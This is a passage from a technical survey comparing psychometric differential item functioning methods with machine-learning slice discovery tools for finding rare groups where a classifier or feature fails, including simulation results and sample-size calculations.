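The statistic is less sensitive to small groups at either end of the ordering. If a share t of the cases lies beyond the break, S equals the ordinary two-group z-statistic multiplied by √(t(1 − t)). For S to exceed 1.358, z must exceed 2.7 if the break splits the cases in half, and 9.7 if the group is 2% of the cases. The Rasch tree's statistic for numerical attributes corrects for this factor but has a higher critical value. Debelak suggests testing other statistics in future work.

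The reversed feature in the example fails badly enough to meet this requirement, but a feature with a milder failure may not. The earlier feature had hit and false alarm rates of 80% and 20% on common inputs and 90% and 30% on rare ones. If the rare inputs were the 200 longest, FairTree's bias statistic for this feature would be about 0.44. The Mantel-Haenszel test easily flagged the same feature when the groups were known.

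FairTree also has a permutation version, which tries every cutpoint and judges significance by shuffling the data, 5,000 times by default. Debelak recommends the running-total version because it performed better in most of the simulations.

### FairTree's simulations

The simulations imitate an essay scorer that predicts whole-number scores from 1 to 4. In the first set, each dataset had five yes/no attributes, and the average error differed between the two groups defined by one attribute. Debelak compared FairTree with SliceLine at α = 0.6, the package's default, and at a tuned value of 0.9. SliceLine detected nothing in any condition at the default, so the table shows its results only at 0.9.

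| Condition | FairTree, running total | FairTree, permutation | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 100 cases | 2.0% | 4.4% | 94.3% |
| False alarms, 500 cases | 3.1% | 4.0% | 25.6% |
| False alarms, 1,000 cases | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Power, minority of 10% in 500 cases | 31.5% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Power, minority of 20% in 500 cases | 90.8% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
| Power, equal groups in 500 cases | 99.9% | 34.2% | 36.2% |

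The average error differed by 0.25 points in the last three rows. FairTree had a power of 0.315 for the 10% minority, so it missed more than two thirds of these differences. In another simulation with a 10% minority but a difference of 0.5 points, it detected 94%.

SliceLine's results follow largely from its scoring formula. A slice containing half of the cases has a positive score only if its average error is more than 1/α times the overall average. At α = 0.6, its average error must be more than five times that of the other half. Even the largest difference in the first simulations, 0.4 points, made the squared error of one half only about one and a half times that of the other, so the default setting could hardly have detected it.

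At α = 0.9, an error 11% above average is enough for SliceLine to return a slice of that size. Five yes/no attributes and up to two conditions give 50 possible slices. In a sample of 100, at least one of them will usually have a high enough error by chance to be returned. Debelak counted any returned slice as a detection, but SliceLine ranks slices for someone to inspect, and its ranking doesn't imply that each one is significant. He also set the minimum slice size to 10 cases. Sagadeeva and Boehm recommend at least 32, which would have excluded most two-condition slices in a sample of 100.

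The comparison also favored FairTree because SliceLine received squared errors, which do not show whether a score was too high or too low. In a second set of simulations, with 500 cases, FairTree's running-total version detected 94% of the differences when only the bias differed between groups, while tuned SliceLine detected 49%. When only the variance differed, SliceLine detected 99% and FairTree 86%. The two had similar false alarm rates of about 5% and 4%.

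FairTree has a clearer advantage with numerical attributes. In one simulation, the scorer's bias changed at age 15, and FairTree detected this every time. SliceLine, which received ages in four bins, detected it 7% of the time. FairTree also found every case in which the scorer penalized only boys writing on one topic, while SliceLine found 49% of them. This combination was fairly easy for a tree to find, because gender and topic each showed some difference on their own.

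Related attributes made the cause of a failure harder to identify. In a simulation where the scorer penalized one topic and boys and girls tended to choose different topics, FairTree always detected a problem, but its precision was only 0.66. In about a third of the runs, it did not correctly identify topic as the only cause. Because topic had three categories, FairTree may have used only half of the data to test it, whereas it could use all of the data to test gender. Tuned SliceLine had a higher precision of 0.85 but detected a problem in only 44% of runs. Strobl and colleagues similarly warn that the attribute a Rasch tree splits on may only be a proxy for the real cause.

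Debelak also tested FairTree on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. He added a constant error for people under 25 and random noise for people working more than 55 hours a week. Both versions of FairTree detected both faults and correctly ignored a randomly shuffled attribute. The running-total version labeled each fault as a change in both bias and variance, while the permutation version classified them correctly. After he put the ages into ten-year bins, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25.

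These results come from FairTree's author, Debelak, and the simulations mostly involve one or two planted faults and at most six attributes. They don't include SliceFinder, the older tool that tests for significance, because Debelak found no current software for it. The results support the claims that FairTree controls false alarms and handles numerical attributes well, but they do not establish that it finds rare failures better than the machine learning tools in general.

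### Running the search on one feature

To use FairTree on a single feature, we can code its response as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, code positive labels as 1 and negative labels as 0, and subtract the label from the response. The residual is 1 for a false alarm, −1 for a miss and 0 when the feature is right. The bias test looks for groups where the balance between false alarms and misses differs. The squared residual is 1 for every error, so the variance test mainly looks for groups with more errors of either kind.

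In the example, false alarms and misses are equally common in every group, so the bias test finds nothing. The variance statistic is 4.8 for length and 4.3 for team, both far above the critical value. FairTree would split the inputs at 40 words. Among the 1,000 long inputs, the statistic for team is 8.6, and a second split isolates the 200 rare inputs.

FairTree would report this failure as a change in variance, which Debelak says often calls for more or better data on the group. More data would not fix this feature, because it systematically points the wrong way in the rare group.

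For such a feature, SliceLine and FairTree's variance test rely on the same information, because squaring removes nothing that the variance test uses. FairTree's advantage in detecting bias would therefore not apply.

FairTree is not strictly a DIF test, because it compares errors without matching inputs on a trait or label. Suppose a feature has a 90% hit rate and a 30% false alarm rate in every group. It is wrong on 20% of inputs in a group that is half positive, but on 28% in a group that is 10% positive. With enough data, FairTree would flag this difference even though the feature has no DIF, and SliceFinder could too if its effect-size threshold were low enough. Chung and colleagues overlook this possibility when they argue that a difference in accuracy implies a difference in hit or false alarm rates.

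To search for DIF with the running-total test, we subtract from each response the average firing rate of all inputs with the same label, instead of the label itself, and run the test separately on positives and negatives. The true label replaces the total score used in a Rasch tree. Changes in base rates no longer affect the test, and opposite differences among positives and negatives cannot cancel. In the example, the statistic for length is 3.4 for both positives and negatives, above the critical value of 1.59 after a Bonferroni correction for two labels and two attributes.

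A tree misses some combinations of attributes because neither attribute shows a difference alone. Running DivExplorer on the hit and false alarm rates as well would cover these combinations.

A feature tends to look worse on a slice found by any of these methods than it would on new data, because the search selects slices for their errors. One solution is to search part of the data and run an ordinary DIF test on the rest. Bodawatte Gedara, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Internal validation methods to detect patient characteristics associated with differential item functioning*, compared ways of dividing the data for a tree-based DIF search. Holding out half gave the fewest false alarms, while 10-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different tenth each time, had the highest power in many conditions. With only 200 rare inputs, holding out half would leave about 100 for the search and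 100 for the test.

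## Searching for groups that no attribute records

A tree can split the inputs at 40 words only if someone has recorded their length. Suppose the dataset in the 10,000-input example contains only the inputs, their labels and the responses of some features. Two kinds of evidence could still point to the 200 rare inputs. Several features may fail on them together, a pattern that psychometric latent-class models can detect. Or the rare inputs may have similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of each input. Most slice discovery methods search the embeddings for such groups.

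### Features that fail together

In the five-feature example, three features share a shortcut, and each is right on 95% of common inputs and 30% of rare ones. Each is wrong on 6.3% of all 10,000 inputs. If their errors were unrelated, all three would be wrong on only two or three inputs (10,000 × 0.063³ = 2.5). They are all wrong on about 70, and 69 of those are rare. This excess of joint failures suggests a hidden group. A single feature's error rate could not reveal this, because 6.3% is compatible with any number of hidden groups.

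A latent class is a group that a statistical model infers from patterns in people's answers. Mixture item response models combine latent classes with item response theory, so an item can be harder for one class than for another even though nobody has observed who belongs to each class. These models suit cases like leaked exam questions, where the people who saw the questions in advance will not say so.

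Most of these models need anchor items that the analyst already knows to be free of DIF. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2025), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, removed this requirement for yes/no items. With T for the trait, their model for item j in class k is

ln(odds of a "yes") = a<sub>j</sub> T + d<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jk</sub>

The discrimination a and intercept d are the same in every class. The DIF effect δ is zero for every item in the reference class and may be nonzero in the others. The trait is normally distributed in each class, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the reference class.

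The likelihood of one person's responses is then

Σ<sub>k</sub> ν<sub>k</sub> ∫ [Π<sub>j</sub> P(R<sub>j</sub> | T, k)] φ<sub>k</sub>(T) dT

where ν<sub>k</sub> is the share of people in class k and φ<sub>k</sub> is the bell curve of the trait in that class. In words, the model calculates how probable the responses are at each trait level in each class, averages over trait levels, and then averages over classes. The likelihood L of the whole dataset is the product over all people.

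Many sets of values give the same L. Adding a constant c to the average trait of a class and subtracting a<sub>j</sub>c from each of its DIF effects changes nothing, which is the problem that Bechger and Maris described for known groups. Wallin and colleagues therefore minimize

−ln L + λ Σ |δ<sub>jk</sub>|

The second term penalizes DIF effects, and a larger λ sets more of them to exactly zero. The items with zero effects serve as the anchors. Like the rule that chooses the scale with the smallest sum of absolute effects, this method assumes that most items are sound. In the five-feature example, it would therefore tend to choose the shortcuts as anchors.

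Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, extended the model to ordered responses, such as four levels of agreement, and to nonuniform DIF. For a yes/no item, their version amounts to

ln(odds of a "yes") = (a<sub>j</sub> + s<sub>jk</sub>) T + d<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jk</sub>

with a penalty on both s and δ. A reversed feature needs the extra term s because its discrimination changes sign in the rare group. The term also makes the scale harder to fix. Halving the spread of the trait in a class and doubling every discrimination there leaves the responses unchanged, so the anchors now have to determine the spread as well as the average.

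Wallin and Huang fit the model in five steps:

1. Fit a model with one class, estimate everyone's trait level, and cluster these estimates to get starting values for the classes.
2. For each person, calculate the probability of each class and trait level under the current values.
3. Use these probabilities as weights to update the values. The new share of a class is its average probability over all people. After updating each DIF effect, move it a fixed distance toward zero and stop at zero. If the distance is 0.05, an effect of 0.80 becomes 0.75 and an effect of 0.03 becomes 0.
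4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the penalized likelihood stops improving.
5. Fit the model again without the penalty, keeping the zeros, because the penalty makes the remaining effects too small.

They do this for ten values of λ and several numbers of classes, and keep the model with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is −2 ln L plus ln(N) for every free parameter, where N is the number of people, so an extra class lowers the BIC only if it reduces −2 ln L by more than ln(N) for each parameter it adds.

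### Finding the items without finding the people

Both teams simulated tests with planted classes. The table shows the results for 1,000 people and 25 items, 10 of which had DIF.

| Model | Size of focal class | People in the wrong class | Uniform DIF found | Nonuniform DIF found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallin, Chen and Moustaki | 10% | 7.8% | 96% | | 0% |
| | 20% | 14.1% | 95% | | 0% |
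| | 50% | 25.6% | 95% | | 0% |
| Wallin and Huang | 10% | 10.0% | 100% | 96% | 1–2% |
| | 30% | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 7–8% |
| | 50% | 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 6–9% |

The models found nearly all the faulty items but were much worse at sorting people into classes. When the focal class was 10% of the sample, Wallin and Huang's model did no better than putting everyone in the reference class, which misclassifies 10% of people. Sorting people with the true parameter values would still have misclassified 9.8%, so the responses contained too little information to do much better. The estimated probabilities were still useful for ranking, since in about 80% of pairs with one person from each class, the person from the focal class had the higher estimated probability of belonging to it.

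For shortcut features, this suggests that a latent-class model could show which features fail in some hidden group without showing exactly which inputs belong to it. Someone could then start by reading the inputs most likely to belong to that group.

These simulations favor the method. Wallin and Huang generated the data from the same kind of model that they then fitted, and all the DIF effects in a class had the same direction. The smallest class was 10% of the sample, so they did not test the method on a group as small as 2%. More data did not always help. With 50 items and two equal classes, false alarms for nonuniform DIF rose from 13.7% to 18.1% when the sample grew from 1,000 to 5,000 people.

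A real mathematics test provides better evidence. Wallin and colleagues analyzed 3,000 students' answers to 26 questions, using a model that had no other information about the students or the order of the questions. It put about 26% of students in a second class and found DIF in exactly the last seven questions, all of which were harder for that class. The obvious explanation is that these students ran out of time. An earlier study reached a similar conclusion by comparing this test with a second version in which those questions came earlier.

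### What a latent class can mean

Most results are harder to interpret. Wallin and Huang applied their model to 4,967 people's answers to 14 personality items about being analytical and tough-minded. The model put 10.9% of the people in a second class and found DIF in ten of the 14 items, which is a lot for a method that assumes DIF is uncommon. Class membership was clearly associated with gender but had little or no association with age or education. Wallin and Huang do not name the class and warn against treating it as a demographic group.

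Finding a second class does not by itself show DIF. Two classes may have different trait distributions even though every item works the same way in both, as *Differential Item Functioning: Methodological Advances in Detection, Identification, and Interpretation* points out. An extra class can also compensate for a wrong assumption in the model. The trait distribution may have a different shape from the one assumed, or items may remain related after the trait is held constant, according to *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (2026).

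The number of classes matters too. In a simulation with two true classes, Wallin and Huang found no DIF when they fitted one class. When they fitted three, they still found all of it, but the false alarm rate doubled, from 4% to 8% for uniform DIF and from 6% to 12% for nonuniform DIF. The BIC favored the correct number of classes.

### Groups that lie together in an embedding

Slice discovery can work with a single feature or model, because it uses the content of the inputs as well as the errors. GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) compresses a model's embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the inputs of each class separately. Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) searches for dense regions of the embedding where the model's loss is high. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out in *CB-SLICE* (2026) that these methods return groups of inputs without explaining what caused the errors.

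Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, added explanations. Domino works in three steps:

1. Embed each input with a model that also embeds text, such as CLIP, which places an image near captions that describe it.
2. Fit a mixture model to the embeddings, the true labels and the predictions of the model under test.
3. Describe each slice with the text whose embedding best matches it.

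In the mixture model, each slice j has a share of the inputs, a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. The likelihood of an input with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ is

Σ<sub>j</sub> P(slice j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]<sup>γ</sup>

Fitting alternates between estimating which slice each input belongs to and updating the slices, much like steps 2 and 3 of the latent-class method. Domino then looks for the slices where labels and predictions differ most. Raising the weight γ makes it group inputs more by the kind of error the model makes and less by similar content. Slices can therefore include inputs the model gets right if γ is low, and inputs with unrelated content if it is high.

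Both extremes can fail in the 10,000-input example. Suppose the embedding contains no information about what makes the rare inputs rare, so they are scattered evenly through it. Every region then has about 2% rare inputs and an error rate of about 6.3%, so no region stands out. Raising γ would produce a slice of missed positives, with 245 common inputs and only 70 rare ones. A latent-class model could still find the rare group if enough features failed on it together.

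Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 constructed tasks with natural images, medical images and recordings of brain activity. The planted slices were rare subclasses (1% to 10% of a class), groups where a correlation with the label did not hold, or groups with many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the slice exactly in 35% of tasks.

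### Clustering on named concepts

Konforti and colleagues replace the general embedding with the predictions of a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Their method, CB-SLICE, changes each predicted concept in turn and keeps the ones that most affect the final prediction on misclassified inputs. It then clusters those inputs by the log odds of the concepts it kept, with two extra terms that favor clusters whose members share the same true and predicted concepts. It describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect membership.

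The researchers used four image datasets with two known failing groups each. In Waterbirds, for example, the background usually matches the type of bird, and the groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. Their main metric, Precision@10, matches each known group to the most similar discovered slice and gives the share of that slice's ten most typical inputs that belong to the group. These are the results for models that learned the concepts first and the classes afterward:

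| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE does best overall, but it needs a list of concepts that covers the cause of the failure. If the list left out the background of the photograph, CB-SLICE could not name the background as the cause.

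### Asking an annotator or a language model

Human annotators can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) start with a few examples of a slice and train a classifier to recognize other members. The method repeatedly selects an example the classifier is uncertain about, and an annotator says whether it belongs to the slice. The researchers tested this on online comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the internal activity of the language model Llama-3.1-8B as the embedding. For a slice called "disagree", the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with membership labels for 250 of 12,504 comments.

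That saves a lot of labeling, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare slices, because a classifier can score well by assigning no comments to them. The method also worked better for slices with characteristic vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, than for "disagree" and "sad", where one of the simpler classifiers hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written hypotheses instead. A language model suggests conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", drawing on general knowledge and descriptions of the images. A second model, which can process images, scores how well each object fits the condition, in effect treating group membership as a matter of degree. The method keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises.

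The basic test for rising errors is rather lenient. It fits a line within many small windows of scores and keeps the steepest slope, so it is more likely to find a steep one by chance. A version that uses rank correlations and corrects for multiple tests performed about equally well, so this leniency does not seem to explain the results.

To evaluate GH-ESD, the researchers built a dataset of more than 12,000 images. Three experts defined 42 failing slices, half for object detection and half for outlining objects, and annotators spent 1,500 hours labeling them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD's Precision@10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of automatically generated tags. GH-ESD also returned far fewer slices to review, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's slices matched an expert's slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

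### Planted slices and unknown ones

Nearly all these numbers measure how well a method finds groups the researchers already knew about. This is weaker evidence than finding an unknown failure.

Planted groups are easy to describe because someone defined them with a label such as "blonde hair", but real failures may have no such description. Researchers also often remove competing errors, which makes the planted groups easier to find. In the GH-ESD dataset, researchers replaced the predictions for every object outside the 42 slices with the correct answers, so only the slices contained errors. In some of their tasks, Eyuboglu and colleagues used simulated predictions, with errors outside the planted slice placed at random. They did this because a trained model may fail on other groups too, and a method that found one of those would be wrongly scored as a failure.

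Precision@10 also counts only the best match among all the discovered slices. Someone looking for an unknown failure does not know which slice that is, and may have to look through hundreds of useless ones before finding it.

Scores on familiar datasets also depend heavily on the setup. On Waterbirds, Domino has a Precision@10 of 1.00 in *GH-ESD* but between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason is that they took their validation images from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are scarcer. CB-SLICE found some failures that nobody had planted, such as a right-hand 3 that the model read as a 2, but the researchers could judge these only by inspection.

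Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, ran a more realistic test. They trained an ordinary image model without planting any errors and showed its slices to 15 computer science students. Each student looked at 12 slices, with 20 images per slice, and described a group on which the model did badly. The researchers then collected other images that fit each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the whole object class.

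| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino helped significantly more than random errors did, while the difference for PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method, could have been due to chance. The percentages cover only the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 images. They searched for these images with CLIP, the kind of model Domino relies on, and this may have favored Domino.

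Slices that were easy to describe were no more likely to be real failures. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit the description, it identified a real failure 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the model's errors within a group and leave out its successes. A slice might show 20 undetected snowy stop signs even if the model detects most stop signs in snow. All three students who saw a slice agreed on its description in only 25% of cases.

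A description is therefore a hypothesis to test on other inputs. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) likewise treats slice discovery in general as a source of candidates that need separate validation. For a shortcut feature, that validation could be an ordinary DIF test on new inputs that fit the description.

### A latent-class model for a table of features

The grid of inputs by features has the right form for a latent-class DIF model. If the true label Y is known, it can replace the trait:

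ln(odds that feature j fires) = (a<sub>j</sub> + s<sub>jk</sub>) Y + d<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jk</sub>

This removes the integral over trait levels. Because the labels fix the scale, the analyst also no longer has to assume that most features are sound. The model should let the share of each class differ between positives and negatives, since a hidden group may have its own base rate.

In the five-feature example, the sound features would have s = 0 and δ = 0 in the rare class. Each shortcut would have s = −7.6 and δ = 3.8, the values logistic regression gives when the groups are known. Adding the second class lowers −2 ln L by about 407, which exceeds the BIC penalty of 74 for its eight extra parameters, so this method would detect the group.

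With only 1,000 inputs, 20 of them rare, the improvement in fit would be about 41, less than the penalty of 55. Selecting by BIC would then give a single class and miss the group, although the shortcuts fail just as badly.

The method also needs at least three features that fail in the hidden group. With only two, many combinations of class size and error rate fit the data equally well. Adding sound features does not help, because they behave the same way in both classes.

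Overlapping features are a more serious problem. If three features were near-copies of one otherwise sound detector that is wrong on 5% of inputs, they would all fail on the same 500 inputs. The model would group these inputs into a class, even if the errors were random and the inputs had nothing else in common. Merging near-copies before fitting would help. It would also help to check whether the suspected inputs share anything besides the errors, since the model uses those errors to define the class.

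Nobody seems to have published a latent-class DIF analysis of a classifier's features. CB-SLICE comes close because it fits a mixture model to a table of inputs by concepts. But it uses only misclassified inputs, and it does not test which concepts work the same way in every group.

The closest precedent may be an older paper, *Socratic Learning* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2016). It studies simple rules that each vote for a label or abstain, based on, for example, whether a caption contains a certain word. The true labels are unknown, so a model estimates both the labels and each rule's accuracy from the votes. In psychometric terms, the rules are items and the label is a latent trait. Varma and colleagues wanted to allow for hidden subsets of the data where a rule is more or less accurate than usual, but they argue that the votes alone contain too little information to model these subsets.

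They solved this by also using the content of the inputs. They train a classifier on the estimated labels and look for properties of the inputs that predict where the classifier disagrees with the rules. They then estimate a separate accuracy for each rule on inputs with those properties. In one example, a rule based on the word "cruise" was much more accurate for pictures with sky in the background. The method reduced error by up to 56% on a text task compared with a model that gives each rule a single accuracy.

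A latent-class DIF model could use content in a similar way, by letting the probability of belonging to a class depend on the embedding. Wallin and colleagues suggest extending their model by linking classes to people's recorded characteristics, and an embedding could replace those characteristics. A rare group would then be easier to find if its members had similar embeddings and several features failed on them, even if neither pattern was strong enough to reveal the group alone.

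## How rare a group can be before the tests miss it

Suppose a feature is wrong on 5% of common inputs and 25% of the inputs in a rare group. Someone labels 16 inputs from the group and flags the feature if it gets three or more of them wrong. If the group is harmless, with the same 5% error rate as the common inputs, the chance of a flag is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ − 16 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁵ − 120 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.043

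With an error rate of 25%, the same calculation gives a power of about 80%, and the test's false alarm rate is 4.3%.

Sixteen inputs are enough only because the failure is large. The feature in the 10,000-input example is wrong on 70% of rare inputs, so a test that labels four of them and flags the feature at two or more errors would catch it 92% of the time. If the error rate rose only from 5% to 10%, the test would need more than 150 labels from the group.

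Finding the 16 inputs is usually harder than testing them. If one input in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 16,000 labeled inputs contains 16 members on average, but almost half of such samples contain fewer. A 95% chance of getting at least 16 takes about 23,000 labeled inputs. A DIF test that matches on the true label needs roughly that many positives and the same number of negatives.

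### Testing a thousand groups

We usually don't know which group to test. If the data divide into 1,000 equally large groups, the same 16,000 labels contain about 16 inputs from each, so we could test them all. But if all 1,000 groups were harmless, the test would still flag about 43 of them. Even with only 20 harmless groups, the chance of falsely flagging at least one is 58%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, which for 1,000 groups means lowering it from 5% to 0.005%. With 16 inputs per group, a flag would then require seven errors, and the power would fall from 80% to 8%. Restoring it takes more labels:

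| Groups tested | Errors needed for a flag | Labels needed from each group | Random labels needed if each group is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 100 | 9 | 44 | 44,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 58 | 58,000 |

Rarity is a bigger obstacle than the number of groups tested. Testing a group that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many labels, while testing 1,000 groups instead of one takes less than four times as many.

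A less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position r with r × 0.05/1,000. If it flags 50 groups, the cut-off is 0.0025 instead of Bonferroni's 0.00005. But if only one group is faulty, the cut-off is usually as strict as Bonferroni's.

### JANUS

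*Measurement Under Selection* presents JANUS, a procedure for deciding which error patterns to report. The user supplies a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether an input is long. JANUS then works in five steps:

1. Divide the inputs into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, calculate the lift on the discovery set, which is the model's error rate on inputs with the property minus its error rate on the others.
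3. Create decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no values across inputs. A decoy has as many "yes" inputs as the original, but only chance can link it to the errors.
4. Find the smallest lift, in either direction, at which the estimated false discovery proportion is at most 10%. Keep the properties that reach it.
5. Recalculate their lifts on the holdout set. Confirm a property if its lift has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points.

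With L real properties and K decoys, the estimate in step 4 is

(L/K × number of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass

For example, suppose 6 of 10 properties and 10 of 200 decoys reach a certain lift. One decoy in 20 passes by chance, so we would expect 0.5 of the 10 properties to pass by chance too. The estimated share of chance results among the 6 that passed is therefore 0.5/6, or 8%, which is low enough.

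The researchers ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. In the controlled audit, the model had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. Half of the 160 questions required three lookups to get from the project to its code, and the other half required one lookup. The model was wrong on 65% of the three-lookup questions and 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. JANUS confirmed six properties, but five of them involve three-lookup questions and probably reflect a single difficulty. The sixth was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

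The other two audits used the public benchmarks MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which tests the understanding of long texts. JANUS confirmed nothing on either, but SliceLine returned groups with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue, compared with 44% overall, and up to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 51% overall.

These groups could be chance findings, but JANUS could also have missed real ones. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern in each:

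| Audit | Questions | Properties tested | Properties confirmed | Power for a 15-point difference | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 160 | 10 | 6 | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The simulated property was present in half of the inputs, a far more favorable case for the tests than a rare group. The audits excluded properties that were too uncommon, so none of them would have tested a group that made up 2% of the inputs.

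A planning formula in the same paper shows the cost of rarity. Let p be the error rate outside the group, δ the true lift, c the minimum lift on the holdout set and π the group's share of the inputs. For an 80% chance of passing the holdout check, the set needs about

0.84²/(δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ)/π + p(1 − p)/(1 − π)]

inputs. For the feature with error rates of 5% and 25%, this is 33 inputs if the group is half of the data and about 13,300 if it is one in 1,000. The discovery set comes on top of that. The larger holdout set would contain only 13 rare inputs, and a harmless group of that size would pass the holdout check about 14% of the time. Most of the protection against false alarms therefore has to come from the discovery stage.

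JANUS's decoys had no clear advantage over standard tests. Like JANUS, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, with a 10% limit and the same holdout check, confirmed the six controlled properties and nothing on the benchmarks. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that every finding was false, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the audit, while Benjamini-Hochberg did so in 1.4% to 1.6%. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 reduced JANUS's rate from 8.4% to 3.7%. For a fixed list of yes/no properties, Benjamini-Hochberg looks like the better choice.

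### Small focal groups in psychometrics

Psychometricians usually ask for groups much larger than 16. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* says each item needs hundreds, if not thousands, of test takers per group. In *DIF Detection With Small Samples*, Yu, Moses and colleagues (2008) call samples below 200 a challenge.

One reason is that they look for smaller differences. *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* uses a simple formula for the smallest difference in item difficulty that is statistically significant, measured in log odds:

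1.96 × 1.88 × √(1/focal group size + 1/reference group size)

The 1.88 is a typical standard deviation. With 100 people in the focal group and 1,000 in the reference group, the smallest observed difference that reaches significance is 0.39. A true difference of that size would reach significance only half the time, and 80% power requires a true difference of about 0.55, which is moderate on the ETS scale. Even an unlimited reference group would lower the 0.39 only to 0.37. Likewise, adding common inputs to a dataset helps little once they far outnumber the rare ones.

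The flagging rule also affects power. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for class C often misses DIF even in large samples, and suggested that better rules could allow smaller minimum sample sizes. For the 16 rare inputs, the class C rule would require four errors instead of three, which lowers the power from 80% to 60%.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is smoothing, which evens out irregularities in the number of people at each test score. Smoothing assumes that the true distribution is smooth, and it helps little when the matching variable is a label with only two values.

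Bayesian shrinkage is more widely applicable. It combines the estimate for one item with what is known about the others:

new estimate = W × observed effect + (1 − W) × average effect

Here W is the variance of the true effects across items, divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the observed effect. A small group has a large standard error, so its estimate moves most of the way to the average. Zwick and Thayer (2002) simulated a version of this shrinkage for Mantel-Haenszel and found it promising even with groups averaging 117 and 40 people. Zwick, Ye and Isham (2012), in *Improving Mantel–Haenszel DIF Estimation Through Bayesian Updating*, similarly used results from earlier administrations of a test and detected more of the items with DIF.

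*An Investigation of the Validity of an Empirical Bayes Approach* (Zwick, Thayer and Lewis, 1997) examines a method that assumes the true effects follow a bell curve. This assumption is risky when most features are sound and a few fail badly. Suppose the effects for a rare group average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. If a feature is wrong on 4 of 16 rare inputs, the method shrinks its estimated error rate from 25% to about 10%. With 40 errors in 160 inputs, the estimate would be 21%. Shrinking the estimates prevents many false alarms, but it also makes a real outlier in a small group look ordinary.

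### Combined categories

Groups shrink quickly as they combine more attributes. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 inputs has fewer than ten per combination on average.

Psychometricians study such combinations as intersectional DIF. Wallin and Huang use the term only for a difference that the separate attributes do not explain. If an item is harder for girls and harder for multilingual students, we expect it to be hardest for multilingual girls. It shows intersectional DIF only if the difference for them is larger or smaller than the two separate effects predict. The 200 long inputs from the second team are a clear case, because the feature works normally on other long inputs and on other inputs from that team.

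*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) simulated decisions about four groups defined by two yes/no attributes. The extra effect of the combination was 0.45 in log odds, about a quarter of the log-odds difference between error rates of 5% and 25%.

| People in each of the four groups | Logistic regression finds the extra effect | Regularized versions find it |
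|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 44–48% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 78–83% |

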